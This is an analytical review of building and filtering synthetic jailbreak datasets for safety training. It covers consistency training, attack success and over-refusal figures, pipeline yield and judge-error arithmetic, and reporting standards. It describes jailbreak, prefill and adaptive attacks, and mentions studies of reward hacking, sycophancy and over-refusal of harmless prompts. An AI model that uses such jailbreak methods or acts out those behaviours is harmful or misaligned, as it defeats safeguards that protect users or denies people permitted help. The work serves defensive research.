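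If the model already refuses the jailbreak, it has little left to learn from the example. If it answers the plain request, there is no refusal to copy, and the training would make the model consistently unsafe. Africa and Mani (2026) showed that this kind of risk is real in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, where they tried seven forms of consistency training on models they had deliberately taught to misbehave. The training usually reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, but more often than not increased sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs.

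The filter is less effective at removing prompts that no longer ask for anything harmful, because the model answers those too. The DeepMind paper doesn't describe a separate check that the answer was harmful. Such prompts were probably rare, since most of the methods the paper lists add text around a request without changing its wording.

Irpan and colleagues don't report how many jailbreaks they started with. If all five models used the same pool, it held at least 1,330 jailbreaks, so the lowest yield was at most 62%. The test results give a rougher estimate. Before training, ASR averaged 47% on the hardest model to jailbreak and 70% on the easiest. If the training jailbreaks worked about as often as the test ones, and the easiest model produced the 1,330 examples, the pool held about 1,900 jailbreaks and the yields ran from 44% to 70%.

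### Matching outputs and matching activations

The team tested two forms of the training. One matches the model's outputs and works like ordinary fine-tuning:

1. The original model answers the plain request.
2. The team pairs that answer with the jailbreak.
3. The model trains for one pass on giving that answer in reply to the jailbreak.

The other form matches activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. The model reads both versions of the request, and training reduces the average of

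‖h(jailbreak) − h₀(plain)‖²

over all layers and over the words that the two versions share. Here h₀ comes from the original model and stays fixed, while h comes from the model in training. The aim is for the model to be in nearly the same internal state when it starts to answer, whether or not it has read a jailbreak. This form uses no responses at all.

An experiment on sycophancy had suggested this might work. When a prompt included a user's wrong answer, Gemma 2 2B avoided that answer 49% of the time. When the researchers copied in the activations from the same question without the suggestion, the figure rose to 86%.

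Training on every position made the model unstable, so the team used only the words that both versions of the prompt share at the end. That limits the method against jailbreaks that add text after the request, because the two versions may share little more than the marker that ends the prompt. Activation matching still made these jailbreaks succeed less often.

### Attack success and over-refusal

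The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. ClearHarm is a set of unambiguously harmful requests, to which the team applied jailbreaks, and WildGuardTest contains human-labelled jailbreak attempts. The look-alikes are harmless prompts from WildJailbreak. DPO, which IMAGINE also used, trained the model to prefer its refusal of the plain request over its answer to the jailbreak.

| Training | ASR, ClearHarm | ASR, WildGuardTest | Harmless XSTest questions refused | Harmless look-alikes refused |
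|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 10.5% | 1.9% |
| Matching outputs | 2.9% | 8.4% | 22.1% | 26.9% |
| Matching activations | 52.2% | 24.0% | 18.6% | 4.8% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 16.3% | 36.2% |
| Responses from Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.2% | 13.9% | 17.4% | 12.5% |

Output matching stopped most of the jailbreaks, but the model then refused about a quarter of the harmless look-alikes. The test had only 105 look-alikes, so the true rate could be anywhere from 18% to 36%. Jiang and colleagues had the same problem with harmful data alone, and the training data here also held no harmless prompts. Irpan and colleagues left them out to compare the methods in isolation, and expected that adding some would fix the over-refusal. They also found milder settings that gave up some safety for fewer refusals.

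Activation matching was less effective on Gemini, but its results varied widely between models. On Gemma 2 27B it cut the ClearHarm rate from 71.3% to 13.5%, and the model refused slightly fewer harmless prompts than before. On Gemma 3 27B the rate fell only from 76.4% to 56.3%. Combining both forms on Gemini did no better than matching outputs alone.

Some of the test jailbreaks used methods from the training data and others didn't. The paper doesn't give separate results for the two groups, so it is hard to tell how well the training works on unfamiliar jailbreaks.

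### Responses from an older model

Irpan and colleagues also describe two ways that stored responses go stale. A developer may change the rules on what to refuse, in which case a model trained on the old responses still learns the old rules. The responses may also come from a weaker model and lower the quality of a newer one trained on them.

To test the effect on quality, they trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on responses from Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the Gemma 3 models on responses from Gemma 2. As the table shows, the older responses left Gemini easier to jailbreak but less prone to over-refusal. Gemma 3 27B had the opposite result, with a lower ClearHarm rate on older responses than on fresh ones (6.1% against 11.0%) but more refusals of the look-alikes (30% against 11%). Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower with older responses on all three models.

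The sycophancy experiments gave a much clearer result, because the stored responses came from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training on them cut Gemini's MMLU score from 90.3% to 66.4%, while fresh responses left it at 89.1%. Responses one generation old therefore seem to do little damage, but much older ones can do a lot. GPT-3.5 Turbo also came from a different company and its responses had a different style, so its age may not fully explain the drop.

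The case for fresh responses is stronger when the rules change. In a post about the study, Irpan and colleagues give the example of a developer who wants a more straightforward tone, even in refusals. The developer would have to regenerate every response in a stored dataset, whereas with consistency training they change how the model answers plain requests, and the next round of training extends the change to jailbreaks.

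### Attackers who adapt

The DeepMind tests used fixed prompts, whereas *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* tested output matching against an attacking model that had trained on each defended model in turn. The attacker had up to 40 tries at each of 83 harmful requests. It succeeded on 94–100% of them before any defence. After output matching, it succeeded on 17% with Qwen3-4B, 12% with Qwen3-8B and none with gpt-oss-20b, according to the paper's appendix (the main text gives lower figures for the two Qwen models).

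The gpt-oss-20b result is less impressive than it looks, because the training badly damaged the model. Its score on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, fell from 62.6% to 3.5%. The researchers made up to nine passes over about 100 examples, whereas Irpan and colleagues made one pass over a much larger set. The damage may therefore come more from the training recipe than from output matching.

In the paper's own method, the model being trained writes an answer to the jailbreak. A frozen copy of the model, which sees only the plain request, then scores each word of that answer by how likely it would have been to write that word. After this training, the attacker succeeded on at most one of the 83 requests. gpt-oss-20b kept most of its ability, but Qwen3-8B's GPQA score fell from 57.1% to 37.9%, which is too large a drop to call "minimal" degradation.

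Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested consistency training against prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. Output matching stopped all of the attacks in their test. The three methods that match internal states did not help, presumably because a prefill attack leaves the prompt unchanged.

### A safer model accepts fewer prompts

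If the training works, it lowers the yield of the next round. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, output matching cut the average ASR over the two test sets from 57.5% to 5.7%. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 jailbreaks like the ones in those tests, and the model refuses all the plain requests. About 575 would pass the filter before training and only 57 after it. The generator hasn't become any worse, but it now produces a tenth as many useful examples. (Irpan and colleagues ran only one round, so this is an extrapolation.)

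A fixed set of techniques may yield almost no working prompts on the strongest models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports that fixed templates succeeded in 80 of 46,956 attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 17 of 46,956 on Claude Fable 5. At the lower rate, a developer would need about 2.3 million candidates to collect 830 working prompts.

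The developer therefore has to change the generator as well. MART and MultiBreak retrain it on recent successes, and SAP's defence loop had it imitate the prompts that still worked. Even an updated generator can fail to find many new successes. In the on-policy study, the attacker was trained against each defended model and still found almost no prompts that worked against the strongest defence, although the attacker was a small model and a more capable one might have done better.

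The judge affects the yield too. Gupta and colleagues needed 64 tries at each WildJailbreak prompt to reach their 48% yield on Llama 3 8B. A later study of Llama 3.1 8B, described below, got harmful answers to 46% of its WildJailbreak prompts with a single try. The models are different, but much of the gap probably comes from the later study's judge, which counted any answer that engaged with the request without a warning as a success, even if the content was fairly mild.

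### When accepted prompts go stale

Fresh responses don't help if the prompts no longer work. The on-policy study used jailbreaks from the dataset that Peng and colleagues released in 2024. Some failed on the newer models before any extra training, so the researchers had another model write replacements until they had working jailbreaks for more than 90% of the training requests. In the test set, only 32–38% of the jailbreaks worked on the undefended models.

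*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which sets out a method for comparing the defences of commercial models, predicts another problem with published prompts: exact copies will work less well because providers patch the jailbreaks that circulate widely.

Chance also affects which prompts fool a model. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compares 150 models with a billion parameters each. The researchers pretrained three models on each of 25 data collections, then made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same training examples in a different order. They measured how often each version failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreaks.

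| What differed between two models | Correlation between their results |
|---|---|
| Only the order of the safety training | 0.984 |
| The pretraining run, on the same data | 0.811 |
| The pretraining run and the data | 0.779 |

Two models with the same data and safety training can still differ noticeably in which jailbreaks work on them. Of 91 jailbreak templates, the one that worked best on one model also worked best on the other in 67% of pairs when only the order of the safety training differed, but in 27% of pairs when the pretraining run differed.

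An old set of accepted prompts can still be useful. Chang and colleagues also took the tenth of the prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on another. The prompts worked about 7% less often when the second model came from a new pretraining run on the same data, and almost as often when only the safety training was reordered. A developer who repeats the same safety training on the same base model can probably keep most of the old set. A new base model is a good reason to test the prompts again, and a change in the safety training is a better one, since the study never made its models safer between tests. The models were also tiny by current standards.

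Classifiers can also learn from jailbreaks that no longer work, but their training data still becomes outdated as attackers change their methods. In *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), which followed jailbreaks over ten months, the share a detector caught fell from 99.8% to 94.5% while its false-positive rate stayed at 0.1%. The study found that frequent retraining on the detector's own labels could keep up with this slow drift if the original training set was large enough.

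### Failed jailbreaks as a contrast

A filter that keeps only working jailbreaks discards the many prompts that the model refused. Li and colleagues reused low-scoring prompts as examples for their generator. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, used failed jailbreaks to train the model itself.

They took 9,938 jailbreaks from WildJailbreak and sampled one response to each from Llama 3.1 8B. According to their judge, 4,571 of the prompts worked and 5,367 did not. They then compared the two groups with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Many of these features match concepts people can recognise.

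The researchers ran the autoencoder on the model's activations at the last word of each prompt, in layer 19 of 32. They picked the 100 features that correlated most strongly with jailbreak success. A working jailbreak activated about 10 of these on average, and a failed one about 5. Some difference was inevitable, because the researchers had chosen features that correlated with success. But working jailbreaks also activated more features overall, which the team took as a sign that these prompts were further from the model's training data.

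The team then averaged the features of the failed jailbreaks and fine-tuned the model so that the working ones produced features closer to that average. This resembles activation matching, except that Irpan and colleagues compared each jailbreak with its own plain request, while Suresh and colleagues compared all of them with a single average. The model learned to refuse the working jailbreaks without example refusals to copy, because it came to represent them like jailbreaks it would refuse.

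On 1,988 prompts held back for testing, compliance fell from 46% to 7%. The paper also reports that about 90% of the test jailbreaks that worked before the training failed afterward. If both figures are correct, the trained model complied with roughly 50 prompts that the original model had resisted. The paper lists the training set size as 8,012, which can't be right, since the training and test sets would then add up to 10,000.

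The side effects appear small. The MMLU score fell by 0.09%, and refusals on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, went from 3.5% to 3.0%. But Suresh and colleagues don't report testing the model on WildJailbreak's harmless look-alikes. Their training could easily make the model refuse those, because it changes how the model represents text written like a jailbreak.

The results come from one small model and one of its layers, and the test prompts came from the same dataset as the training prompts. The researchers didn't test the defence against other kinds of jailbreak or against attackers who adapt to it.

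Some of the failed prompts may also have been poor examples of refusal. The judge counted a prompt as failed if the model declined or gave only general or theoretical information. A jailbreak that had lost its harmful intent could get such a general answer and be counted as failed, which would pull the average towards ordinary harmless prompts. A developer who wants to reuse rejected prompts in this way should keep only those the model clearly refused.

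The study also doesn't show how much the failed jailbreaks contributed. Suresh and colleagues compared their trained model with the original, but not with a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way to refuse the same working prompts. WildJailbreak had already reported large reductions with ordinary refusals, so a developer would need that comparison before building a sparse autoencoder into a training pipeline.

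## Yields compared, and what a low yield costs

Suresh and colleagues published how many prompts they tried and how many worked, which gives a yield of 46%. Many other projects published only the number of prompts they kept. Some counts are also available for two other datasets, both made mainly for testing.

### Counts from two more datasets

*CARES* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of medical prompts. Four models each wrote 50 prompts for every combination of eight safety principles and four levels of harm, from harmless to severe. Removing near-duplicates cut these 6,400 candidates to 5,340, or 83%. The same models then wrote three disguised versions of each remaining prompt, bringing the total to about 21,000. GPT-4 and human reviewers checked whether each rewrite kept the original prompt's intent, disguised that intent well enough and read well. About 18,000 prompts remained.

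The paper describes this check only for the rewrites. If all 5,340 originals stayed, about 12,700 of the 16,020 rewrites passed, a yield of 79%. The drop from 21,000 to 18,000 prompts gives a yield of 85%, but the 21,000 include the originals.

*DecipherGuard* (2025), a study of classifiers that block jailbreaks, applied ten jailbreak techniques to 1,879 harmful requests. It lists 18,790 jailbreaks, exactly ten times the number of requests, so it apparently dropped none.

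The table compares these datasets with the earlier cases. "Est." marks a figure worked out from other published numbers.

| Project | Seeds or starting material | Candidates | Accepted | Checks | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 32 plain requests | 500 | 317 (63%) | Duplicates; two models must not answer | Testing |
| Deng and colleagues, SAP200 | Hand-written jailbreaks, number not published | Not published | 1,600 | Trial on a target model | Refusal training, testing |
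| Peng and colleagues | One jailbreak for each of six strategies | About 6,000 | About 6,000 (near 100%) | None described | Input classifier |
| *WildTeaming at Scale*, jailbreaks | 50,050 plain requests, 500 groups of tactics | Not published | 82,728 | Subject, risk, common openings | Refusal training |
| Gupta and colleagues | WildJailbreak prompts | 5,000 | 2,388 (48%) | Trial, 64 responses each | Refusal training |
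| Suresh and colleagues | WildJailbreak prompts | 9,938 | 4,571 (46%) | Trial, one response each | Training on internal features |
| Song and colleagues | 2,201 conversations, 3,010 requests | Not published | 10,389 (at most 38%, est.) | Trial on four models; similarity to the request | Testing |
| Sharma and colleagues | Written rules, known jailbreak styles | Not published | Not published | Refusals | Input and output classifiers |
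| *Baszta*, self-harm | A few sentence openings | 200 requests | 14 (7%) | The provider's content filter | Classifier, but the team switched to templates |
| Irpan and colleagues | HarmBench requests | Not published | 830–1,330 per model | Model refuses the plain request and answers the jailbreak | Consistency training |
| Chen and colleagues, rewrites | 5,340 plain prompts | 16,020 (est.) | About 12,700 (79%, est.) | Intent, disguise, quality | Testing |
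| *DecipherGuard* | 1,879 plain requests | 18,790 | 18,790 (100%) | Apparently none | Testing |

For MART and IMAGINE, the closest figures to a yield are success rates. Between 10% and 32% of the prompts from MART's generator worked, depending on the round, as did between 8% and 20% of IMAGINE's, depending on the target. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (Hossain, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) used an automatic score to select 24,220 of 114,912 composed prompts (21%). It used the selected prompts to train prompt generators rather than a defence.

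### Why an average would mean nothing

These percentages measure different things. The 7% for *Baszta* is the share of requests that a company's content filter let through. Wei and colleagues' 63% depends mostly on how similar two plain requests had to be for the team to count them as duplicates. The yields at or near 100% come from projects that apparently checked nothing, so including them would raise the average only because those prompts went unchecked.

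The starting points also differ. Gupta and colleagues and Suresh and colleagues both began with WildJailbreak prompts, which had already passed two filters, so their yields of nearly half don't count the candidates those filters removed. In the WildJailbreak team's attack experiment, at most about 68% of candidates passed both filters. If the same was true of the training data, at most a third of the original candidates would have been usable for the model that Gupta and colleagues trained. The similar yields of 48% and 46% also came from different models, judges and numbers of tries.

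Yields from different projects are therefore a poor guide to what a new project will need. A developer will learn more by running a few hundred candidates through the planned checks and counting how many each one rejects.

### How the pass rates multiply

Suppose a developer wants 5,000 accepted prompts and runs five checks. The pass rates below are invented, and each is based only on the prompts that reach that check.

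| Check | Pass rate | Prompts left from 62,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Not a refusal | 0.8 | 49,600 |
| Asks for the same thing as the original | 0.7 | 34,720 |
| Still harmful | 0.6 | 20,832 |
| Works on the target model | 0.4 | 8,333 |
| Not a near-copy of another prompt | 0.6 | 5,000 |

Four of the five checks pass more than half of the candidates that reach them, but the overall yield is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 8.1%, so the developer needs about 62,000 candidates. Improving the lowest rate helps most. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 would reduce the number of candidates needed to about 41,000.

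Measuring each check's pass rate on the full set of candidates and then multiplying the rates would underestimate the yield. The same prompts often fail several checks, since a rewrite that has changed the subject may well have become harmless too. Multiplying would count those losses twice.

The share of prompts that pass the near-copy check also falls as the dataset grows, because each new prompt has more earlier ones to resemble. In a simple model where a generator picks at random from N equally likely prompts, n picks produce N(1 − e^(−n/N)) different ones on average. In the example, 8,333 working prompts gave 5,000 different ones, which corresponds to an N of about 7,400.

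With that N, going from 5,000 accepted prompts to 6,000 would take almost 30,000 more candidates, compared with 12,400 at the original yield. The developer could never get more than 7,400 accepted prompts, however many candidates the generator produced. Real generators produce some phrasings more often than others, so the repeats would probably start earlier. A small pilot will therefore overestimate the pass rate for a large dataset, and past some point changing the seeds or the generator will help more than further sampling.

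### Cost and the order of the checks

Let c₀ be the cost of writing a candidate, c₁, c₂ and so on the costs of the checks in order, and p₁, p₂ and so on their pass rates. The developer pays for the first check on every candidate but for the second only on those that pass the first. The cost per accepted prompt is therefore

(c₀ + c₁ + p₁c₂ + p₁p₂c₃ + …) / (p₁p₂p₃ …).

If the checks are independent, their order doesn't affect which prompts survive, so the yield below the line stays the same. The order does affect the cost above it. Take two neighbouring checks, A and B. Running A first costs c_A + p_A·c_B per prompt, and running B first costs c_B + p_B·c_A. A should go first if

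c_A / (1 − p_A) < c_B / (1 − p_B).

Each check rejects a share 1 − p, so the developer should divide each check's cost by that share and run the checks from the lowest result to the highest. The costs below are invented for the same five checks.

| Check | Cost per prompt, cents | Share rejected | Cost ÷ share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.005 |
| Near-copy | 0.004 | 0.4 | 0.01 |
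| Still harmful | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Same request | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.33 |
| Works on the target model | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.83 |

If writing a candidate costs 0.1 cents, this order costs 3.0 cents per accepted prompt. The order in the earlier table costs 4.5 cents, and the reverse of this order costs 8.0 cents. The trial on the target model rejects the most prompts, but it should still come last because it is so expensive.

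The checks aren't fully independent. If the developer removes near-copies before the trial, they may discard a prompt that would have worked and keep a similar one that fails. Keeping two or three prompts from each group of near-copies until after the trial would reduce that risk.

Removing duplicates early can also reduce the number of prompts to rewrite. Chen and colleagues removed them before writing their disguised versions, which saved 3,180 rewrites. They also used locality-sensitive hashing, which groups texts that are likely to be similar so that a program needn't compare every pair. Comparing every pair among 62,000 prompts would take 1.9 billion comparisons.

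Real costs can be low. If SAP200's yield was 54% to 62%, as in the rerun by Li and colleagues, the team's $10 paid for 2,600 to 3,000 candidates, at less than 0.4 cents each. At that price, 62,000 candidates would cost a little over $200. Generating them would take about a month at SAP's pace, but a developer could finish sooner by running many requests at once. For a project of this size, the money is a smaller problem than the errors that enter the dataset when the yield is low.

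### Why a low yield magnifies the judge's errors

Suppose a judge passes 90% of good candidates and 10% of bad ones. If 500 of 1,000 candidates are good, it accepts 450 good prompts and 50 bad ones, so a tenth of the accepted set is bad. If only 100 are good, it accepts 90 good prompts and 90 bad ones, so half the accepted set is bad even though the judge is as accurate as before.

The judge in Li and colleagues' check was somewhat better, catching 92% of harmful responses and wrongly flagging 6% of safe ones. The table shows how much of the accepted set would be bad with each judge.

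| Share of candidates that are good | Bad prompts accepted, invented judge | Bad prompts accepted, Li and colleagues' rates |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 6% |
| 10% | 50% | 37% |
| 1% | 92% | 87% |

The share of bad candidates that a judge accepts matters much more here than the share of good ones it rejects. A developer can generate more prompts to replace the rejected good ones, but that won't remove the bad prompts already in the set.

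When few candidates are good, the judge's errors also inflate the measured yield. The hypothetical judge passes 90% of good candidates and 10% of bad ones, so if 10% of candidates are good, it accepts 18% of them all, and the developer would report nearly twice the true share. If y is the share accepted, t the share of good candidates the judge passes and f the share of bad ones it passes, the true share of good candidates is (y − f) / (t − f). Here that is (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 10%. The correction works only if the developer has measured t and f on similar prompts.

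Developers often test judges on an easier mix of examples than a low-yield pipeline produces. Deng and colleagues tested SAP's judge on 50 harmful responses and 50 refusals, the mix expected if half the candidates work. The sample is also small. A judge that makes no mistakes on 50 bad examples could still accept almost 6% of bad candidates. At that rate, if only a tenth of the candidates were good, over a third of those accepted could be bad.

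The problem is worst with the strongest target models. Fixed templates succeeded 17 times in 46,956 attempts on Claude Fable 5. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe response in 1,000 would add about 47 false successes. When the success rate is this low, a person should read every prompt the judge accepts, which is feasible because there would be so few.

For larger sets, a second judge can help. If it had the same error rates as the invented judge and made its mistakes independently, keeping only the prompts that pass both judges would reduce the bad share from half to a tenth, but would lose 19% of the good prompts instead of 10%. The real improvement would be smaller because judges tend to share some weaknesses, such as giving too much weight to an apology.

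*CultureGuard* (2025), which builds multilingual safety data, used a jury of four models to label synthetic jailbreaks paired with responses. It kept an example only if the majority agreed with the label from one of them, Qwen3-235B, and collected 10,000 English examples. As with WildJailbreak's classifier data, requiring agreement probably removed borderline examples.

### What happens if the rejects stay in

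The damage a bad prompt does depends on why it is bad and how the developer uses it. A failed attack that still asks for something harmful is a correct training example for an input classifier. The rapid-response study supports this only indirectly, since it never tested failed attacks separately from working ones.

In refusal training, a failed attack paired with a refusal is still a correct example, but the model may have little to learn from it. IMAGINE's prompts improved the models' defences even though most of the prompts failed as attacks, so failed attacks may still help. Training on 700 examples selected from 40,000 gave most of the benefit of the full set, which suggests that many prompts in a large pool add little.

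Test sets are the exception: a developer should still remove attacks that can't work on any model.

In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) tested some of these choices with plain requests. They wanted to stop models from losing their safety training during later fine-tuning on subjects such as mathematics. They had each model write and answer 512 requests on each of 38 harmful subjects, 19,456 in all. These pairs made up a tenth of the fine-tuning data.

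The table gives the average share of harmful answers after fine-tuning. The filters on requests are cumulative, and the last two rows are alternatives.

| Safety data added | Llama 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.28% | 0.95% |
| Unfiltered | 5.91% | 0.55% |
| Requests with unusually predictable or garbled wording removed | 5.72% | 0.54% |
| Near-duplicates also removed | 6.24% | 0.55% |
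| Off-topic requests also removed | 5.99% | 0.57% |
| Unsafe answers also dropped | 4.99% | 0.55% |
| Unsafe answers replaced with refusals | 0.58% | 0.50% |

Filtering the requests made no clear difference on either model. On Llama 3, almost all the improvement came from correcting the model's unsafe answers, so deleting those examples instead would have removed the most useful part of the data.

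The comparison somewhat favours correction. Fang and colleagues tried to make half the safety examples corrected ones, although unsafe answers typically made up less than a tenth of the pool, so some of the gain may come from this higher proportion. The experiment is also a weak test of removing duplicates, because each training run used only about 700 to 1,000 safety examples, and a small random sample contains fewer near-copies than the full set.

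Harmless prompts labelled "harmful" do more damage because training on them causes over-refusal, as Anthropic found with attacks that had drifted from the original question. None of the cases includes over-refusal rates with and without such prompts, so the size of the effect is unknown.

*GR-SAP* gives an example of how these labels arise. Llama 3 wrote a request for a vivid murder scene for a crime novel and then agreed to write it. The paper presents this as a safety failure, and its method replaces such answers with refusals, though many people would consider the request harmless. The study measured harmful answers and accuracy on the new subjects, neither of which would show whether the model had started refusing requests like this one.

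*CARES* has a similar problem in one of its examples. The original prompt asks how a hospital administrator could overbill insurers without triggering an audit. The indirect version asks which practices might *unintentionally* inflate claims, as an auditor might. If that version kept the original's label, a model that answered it would lose points. Chen and colleagues found that models did especially badly on the most harmful prompts and suggested that the disguises were responsible. Part of that result could instead come from rewrites that lost the original's harmful intent.

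Refusals left among the candidates probably do less damage to an input classifier than to an output classifier, which could learn to block refusals. Few users write prompts that sound like a chatbot's apology, so in an input classifier's training data the refusals mostly waste space. These are inferences, as none of the cases tested a dataset with its refusals left in.

### Duplicates and lost coverage

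A near-copy has the right label, but it gives extra weight to one kind of attack without covering a new one. *Chain of Risk* (2026) pooled prompts from seven public datasets and removed duplicates so that repeated or slightly edited attack templates would not give some sources or styles too much influence. About 43,000 prompts remained.

In the rapid-response study, training on varied prompts worked far better than the same amount of training on repeated ones, which is again the best evidence that copies add little.

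Near-copies can also make a defence look better than it is if some fall in the training set and others in the test set. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) compared the prompts in AdvBench with one another. AdvBench is the 520-prompt collection from which Peng and colleagues took their requests. At a similarity threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of the prompts had a near-copy, and at 0.85, about 89% did. Some of Peng and colleagues' test requests were therefore probably near-copies of training requests, although none was identical.

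Strict selection can reduce coverage even when it removes no duplicates. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues measured this in *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) while building a benchmark from 200 harmful requests. They generated a pool of jailbreaks, tried them on four small models, and then compared four ways of choosing which to keep. The table shows how the chosen prompts did on ten other models.

| How the team chose prompts | Attack success rate | Requests included | Requests with at least one success |
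|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 53.1% | 95% | 66.7% |
| Most successful overall | 81.8% | 77.5% | 66.9% |
| Best for each request in turn | 73.3% | 100% | 85.4% |
| Best for each request, then most successful overall | 80.3% | 100% | 81.0% |

Keeping the most successful prompts raised the success rate by almost 29 percentage points, but those prompts broke the models on no more requests than randomly chosen ones did, because the extra successes came from more prompts for the same requests. Choosing one prompt for every request first, then filling the remaining places with the most successful prompts, covered every request and lowered the success rate by only 1.5 points.

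The same approach should help with training data, although the study didn't test that. A developer whose pipeline accepts 8% of candidates will find that some requests or tactics produce most of the accepted prompts. Setting a minimum number of accepted prompts for each request and tactic would require generating more candidates, but it would prevent the easy ones from filling the dataset.

### Whether accepted prompts resemble real attacks

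A prompt can pass every check and still be unlike anything an attacker would write. The checks compare it with the original request, a judge's criteria for harm and the behaviour of one or more target models, but not with real attacks. Golchin and Wetter argue that widely used safety datasets are a poor match for real attacks because their harmful wording is unrealistically obvious.

The ten-model test suggests that a trial on a few small models can find weaknesses that other models share, but it doesn't show whether attackers would find the same ones. Better evidence comes from Anthropic's test of rapid response, in which variants of earlier human attacks helped stop most of the later ones. But WildJailbreak gave two newer models only modest protection against PAIR.

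A dataset of only working jailbreaks also doesn't reflect the attacks a deployed input classifier will see. Most of the human attacks that Anthropic sampled failed even on a helpful-only model, so many of the attempts will be clumsy or broken. This is another reason to keep failed attacks in the classifier's training data if they still ask for something harmful.

A developer could check for realism by collecting real jailbreaks that appeared after the seeds and training a simple classifier to tell them from the accepted synthetic prompts. If the classifier separates them easily, the features it relies on would show what the generator is getting wrong. Testing the finished defence on those later jailbreaks would show whether the difference affects its performance.

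### Counts a dataset paper should publish

Some papers already report most of the figures needed for this arithmetic. Wei and colleagues give the number of prompts after each step, and Gupta and colleagues separate prompts that never worked from those that always did. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* breaks down its final set of harmful jailbreaks by source, with 15,050 from WildJailbreak, 3,999 from a persuasion method called PAP, 3,359 from PAIR and 355 from GPTFuzzer. If it also gave the number of candidates from each source, readers could see which generators lose the most prompts.

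Laboratories have good reasons to withhold some details of their defences, but totals like these would tell an attacker very little. A paper that presents a dataset of generated jailbreaks should give:

- the number of seeds and where they came from
- the number of requests sent to the generator, how many the provider blocked and how many the generator refused
- the exact number of prompts entering and leaving each check, in the order the project ran them, including any removed by hand
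- the threshold for each check and, for a trial, the target models and the number of responses sampled per prompt
- the share of good and bad candidates that the judge passes, measured on candidates from the pipeline itself
- the share of near-duplicates in the first and last batches, so that readers can see whether the generator was running out of new prompts
- the number of candidates and accepted prompts for each generator, tactic and harmful subject
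- the share of bad prompts in a random sample of the accepted set that people have read (with 400 prompts, an error rate of 10% would be accurate to about three percentage points)
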